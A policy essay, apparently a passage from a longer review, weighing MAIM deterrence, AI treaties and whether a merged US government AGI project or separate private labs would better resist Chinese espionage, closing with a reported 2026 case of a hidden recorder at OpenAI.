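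Supporters of a government project could also try to make it harder to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and leave the site open to sabotage during construction. Spreading the project across many sites looks more promising. Mazarr says that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, his objection to MAIM also counts against the desert compound, which would give an attacker a single target.

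Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain the United States.

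A critic of the government project needs only the first two of the three steps, which imply a 42% chance of serious attacks. The chance that the attacks would come and the United States would not back down is about 17%. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, and the attacks might be purely digital. But someone who accepts the guesses can doubt that MAIM would keep the peace and still think that a race for superintelligence would probably be dangerous.

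In 2026, two of the RAND critics proposed alternatives. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and wants both to disperse, hide and harden their sites so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of both racing and restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues would see such hardening as a provocation.

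Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country total power. If he is right, China has little reason to attack, but Aschenbrenner also loses his reason for a crash project.

### Treaties with and without threats

Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against building superintelligence. They think it would need little enforcement, because a side that trusted the other even moderately would not want to break it. Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They think superintelligence is an easier case, because satellites can already see the largest data centers and states could keep superintelligence projects separate from the AI that their armies and companies use every day.

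That separation may not last. Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty would be harder to verify if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measured, the computing needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 64 in four years. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect the same kind of progress to make MAIM temporary.

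Hendrycks and colleagues are much less hopeful about promises. They say militaries want exactly the dangerous abilities that a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless." In terms of the payoff table, they think the temptation to race alone is much stronger than Katzke and Futerman do. They favor inspections backed by the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to accept inspectors without strong pressure, which fear of sabotage could supply.

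The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Katzke and Futerman also write that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough." They hope leaders will see the danger and hold back before anyone makes threats. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threats to be explicit so that nobody misjudges them. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM can prevent a race only if the people who matter already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't.

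### Would private labs be any safer?

China's motive to attack does not depend on who owns the data center, so the argument counts against any attempt to build superintelligence alone, public or private. Hendrycks and colleagues write that large companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". Beijing would have little reason to think that Washington would leave a company's superintelligence unused.

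A government project could still make an attack more likely, because it would put more of the work in one place and its purpose would be harder to present as commercial. If it also stopped the leaks, China would lose the means by which it might expect to catch up. Rivals would have less to fear from several competing companies with imperfect security, but only while none of those companies had a decisive lead.

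Unlike a company, though, a government can sign a treaty, admit foreign inspectors to its own sites and threaten retaliation. Attacks on private labs might also bring about the project the critics oppose, since Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role if China starts sabotaging American AI.

Delaney suggests that people who prefer an American race should look for ways to convince China that the United States will not use its lead to crush it. But once the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could hold it to its word. Delaney's most concrete idea is to build the promise into the AI by giving it rules against helping to overthrow foreign governments or to create another AI without those rules. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

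## Could private labs with government help be secured as well?

Aschenbrenner wants to merge the labs partly because he thinks they cannot protect themselves. But the government could protect them without merging them, so his argument depends partly on how much harder several companies are to guard than one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two options in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI.

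They call development centralized if only one Western project does pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Washington could do this by merging the labs or closing all but the leader. By this definition, five labs under strict federal supervision are still five projects. The number of projects and the degree of state control are separate choices, though Aschenbrenner's proposal combines them.

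### One target or several

Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more secure, other things being equal. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one lab and closer ties to the government's security experts.

But a single project might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, leaving less time to build defenses. The government could also provide strong security to several labs or require them to have it. Companies would have a huge financial incentive to comply, although Forethought admits that officials might find compliance hard to audit.

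A single government project could give more or fewer people access than separate labs do. Three labs need three security systems, but the risk of bribery or blackmail depends more on how many people work on the technology in total. In the comments on a forum version of the note, Davidson and Hadshar give the example of three labs with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and spent heavily to beat China, the new project might employ 1,000 people, giving spies more than three times as many targets.

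Aschenbrenner expects a core team of only a few hundred, and security depends more on how many people know the important secrets than on how many work on the project. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were building. The spies who did the most damage worked at Los Alamos, where scientists did know. A large project could therefore be safe if it kept its secrets within a small group, though this would slow research.

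Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, and does not say which effect would be larger. Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he wants the project mainly because of China. Hendrycks and colleagues think private labs can be made secure against terrorists and rogue insiders. If both groups are right, the clearest security benefit of a merger would be against thieves whom the labs could stop without merging.

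Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, not because it would fail to stop spies. They list security first among the ways they could be wrong. They see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though they add that they are "not experts here."

Some of their ideas for limiting power would also make theft easier. To stop one lab from getting too far ahead, they suggest making it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Each sale would give another company a copy of valuable weights.

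### The weakest lab

One commenter on the forum objected that a group of labs is only as secure as its weakest member. Hadshar replied that the labs only need to be secure enough for the risks involved, not as secure as a single project. She expected that the government could bring two to five projects to SL4, which should stop most operations by leading state hackers, and perhaps to SL5.

She did not explain how she reached the estimate, which seems optimistic about SL5, a level RAND thought nobody could reach in 2024. If SL5 requires new data centers, as the Harrises' expert believed, five labs would need at least five, and all five labs would compete for the few people who know how to defend against a top intelligence agency. SL4 for several labs seems more plausible, because RAND thought it achievable and much of the work is copying an existing design.

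Another commenter tried some made-up numbers. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If there are three labs instead, the spies have to divide their effort, so their chance against each lab might fall to 33%. The chance that at least one of the three loses its weights is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. More generally, if there are *n* labs and each has a chance *p* of a successful theft, the chance of at least one theft is

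*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

The table extends the example to other numbers of labs. The last column gives the highest risk each lab could have if the group is to be as safe as the single project.

| Number of labs | Chance of at least one theft at 33% per lab | Risk per lab that would match the single project's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 29% |
| 3 | 70% | 21% |
| 5 | 86% | 13% |

For five labs to be as secure overall as the single project, spies would have to be about a quarter as likely to succeed against each lab as against the project. That would be hard for labs with smaller budgets to achieve.

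The formula probably exaggerates the problem, though, because it treats each attempt as independent. If the government gave every lab the same equipment and vetting, the labs would share many of the same flaws, so a break-in method would tend to work on all of them or none. In the extreme case, where that is always true, a theft is no more likely with five labs than with one.

The formula also treats every theft as equally bad, but spies gain less by robbing a lab that is six months behind the leader. The commenter had a good answer to this, which is that people who want several projects usually want them to keep one another's power in check, and that works only if the projects are about equally capable. The closer the labs are in capability, the more damage a theft from the weakest one does. A theft from a merged project might also do more damage than a theft from one company, because the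 thief could get every lab's methods at once.

### Would China really try harder?

A third commenter disputed that a merger would give China more reason to steal, arguing that a model of a given ability is worth the same to China whether a company or the government built it. The commenter therefore thought Hadshar and Davidson should compare the two arrangements at the same level of AI, not on the same date. The merged project then looks better, because it faces the same thieves with stronger defenses.

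Davidson and Hadshar answered that if Washington pooled all its resources to build AGI quickly, Beijing would conclude that AGI was the one thing that mattered and that the United States meant to dominate. The commenter found this plausible but pointed out that Washington might centralize AI to make it safe, which would send a different message. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a project to beat China seemed much more likely.

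Of RAND's security levels, only SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations a leading state cares about most. If a merger made stealing American AI one of those operations, a merged project with SL4 security could be less safe than separate labs with the same security. But this effect must shrink as AI improves, because once a company is close to superintelligence, China has reason to make it a top target whoever owns it.

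### What money cannot buy

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, opposes Aschenbrenner's race to superintelligence because he thinks such a race too often ends in human extinction. But in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he strongly agrees that the labs need to be locked down. He wants their security to rise steadily toward what the government would demand for military secrets of similar power. He says the labs could not manage this "even if they understood the gravity of the situation." If the government coordinated the work, every lab would share the burden and none would fall behind its competitors by being careful.

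Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the project would look much like Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid private companies to develop Covid vaccines. Mowshowitz thought this sounded like a private effort that hands its results to the government. The government would help with security and perhaps money, he wrote, "but what else is it going to be contributing?" If it would contribute little else, it could provide the same help and leave the companies separate.

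Mowshowitz thinks any company that controlled superintelligence would in effect become the government, so the existing government has to intervene at least enough to prevent that. In a longer response later that month, he was 95% confident that officials must insist on better security and 85% confident that they must help provide it. He allowed that a startup's speed might be an advantage, and that the labs might still be able to defend themselves if they wanted to badly enough.

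He also put the chance of some form of partial nationalization at 70% if Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the pace of AI. But he was not convinced that officials would really be in charge. Aschenbrenner had offered Boeing's relationship with the Pentagon as a model, but Mowshowitz thought Boeing had been hollowed out in a way that a true arm of the government would not have been.

Juraj Bednar makes a much stronger claim for the private sector in *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*, arguing that governments "do not have anything special" to offer. If a company's secrets are valuable enough, it can buy the best security on the market, which he thinks is much better than what the government would provide for free. He writes from what he calls a "somewhat" cypherpunk perspective, one that favors strong encryption and distrusts the state.

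His evidence is that the American military cannot keep its accounts in order and that private companies have made most of the recent progress in space. Neither fact is about keeping secrets. The CIA and NSA leaks would have been better evidence, as would the slowness of security clearances. But RAND's finding that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community counts directly against his argument. A company can hire former NSA employees, but it cannot buy the agency's latest intelligence on a Chinese operation or the legal power to run agents against a foreign spy service.

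His argument about value also has a gap, because a sensible company bases its security spending on what a theft would cost it. If China copied a model for its army or its own researchers, the American lab might not lose any customers, but the United States could lose its lead. The best available security may therefore cost more than any company has reason to pay.

Keeping secrets is only Bednar's second choice. He would prefer AI companies to work fully in the open, which would let China read everything and leave it nothing to steal.

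### Control without a merger

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a division of labor between companies and the state. Their measures include programs to detect disloyal insiders, better vetting, penetration tests (in which friendly hackers try to break in) and intelligence about threats. All of this could start without a merger. By their account, current security is weak, and spying on most AI companies would take only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service.

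The government could go much further and still leave the companies separate. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post expects the government to take control of the labs well before AI transforms the world, but not to combine them. Some researchers call this soft nationalization, in which officials gradually increase their control through rules, contracts and pressure, and take ownership only as a last resort. The table lists some of the powers relevant to espionage.

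| What the government would control | Lighter measures | Heavier measures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Security clearances for key researchers | Limits on foreign travel, or compulsory government employment |
| Computers | Compulsory reports of break-ins | Required defenses, tested by government hackers |
| Research | Sharing key findings with a federal agency | Export controls or classification |
| Management | Officials stationed inside the lab | Seats on the board, or a complete buyout |

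Several of these measures have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American power plants, and the Pentagon sets cybersecurity rules for its contractors. Others would be drastic for a software company. In a hypothetical scenario that researchers set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia offer leading AI scientists tens of millions of dollars a year, and Washington responds by restricting where the scientists can work and travel. That would protect methods the scientists know from memory, but it might also deter foreign researchers from coming.

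The researchers who developed the idea meant it as a forecast and did not recommend any of these powers. They thought a full takeover unlikely because companies each worth more than a trillion dollars have built their plans around their AI labs. Their critics replied that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get around the legal and financial obstacles. If so, helping the labs could be the first stage of a takeover.

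The heavier measures already amount to nationalization in the broad sense. A commenter on the Forethought note similarly argued that regulation this strict is effectively centralization. Davidson and Hadshar disagreed, because with several supervised companies, no one organization would have sole control of the technology. That difference matters a great deal for the balance of power, but preventing espionage depends more on whether somebody can impose the measures and check that the labs comply.

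American defense companies offer a rough test of private work under state security rules, and they have kept secrets about as well as the government has. Lockheed designed and built the F-117 stealth fighter in secret. But in 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would rely on similar arrangements, so these cases are as relevant to his version of the project as to private labs with government help.

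### The OpenAI recording device

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Officials say he aimed to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the Justice Department's account and reports that the defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. The accused engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say he used an office productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. They say he hid the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television on about September 28. OpenAI staff found it about two days later, and its contents were encrypted.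 On October 5 he allegedly returned and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar device with his wallet and ID.

If the account is accurate, it supports the experts who told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that human sources were the biggest worry. A recorder in the right room could pick up a valuable training method without anyone accessing a computer that holds weights. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), but conversations in the room could still have been recorded.

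He is charged with intercepting conversations or trying to. Prosecutors can prove that without showing that he worked for anyone, so the case is not evidence of theft by a state. A rule against hiring Chinese citizens would not have kept him out, because he is a Saudi national.

OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the device quickly. But the complaint also cites his questions to a chatbot about how to build a recorder, and a professional spy would be unlikely to leave a trail like that. Catching a disgruntled or greedy employee is the kind of protection RAND expects at SL3. The case is little evidence of whether OpenAI would catch an agent backed by a foreign intelligence service, because the public hears only about devices that are found.

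Governments miss such devices too. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside. It hung in his residence for seven years before the Americans discovered it.

A government project could make this kind of spying harder by banning personal electronics, searching bags and holding important meetings in shielded rooms. Private defense contractors already do all three where they handle classified work. OpenAI could do the same without a merger, if its researchers would put up with it.
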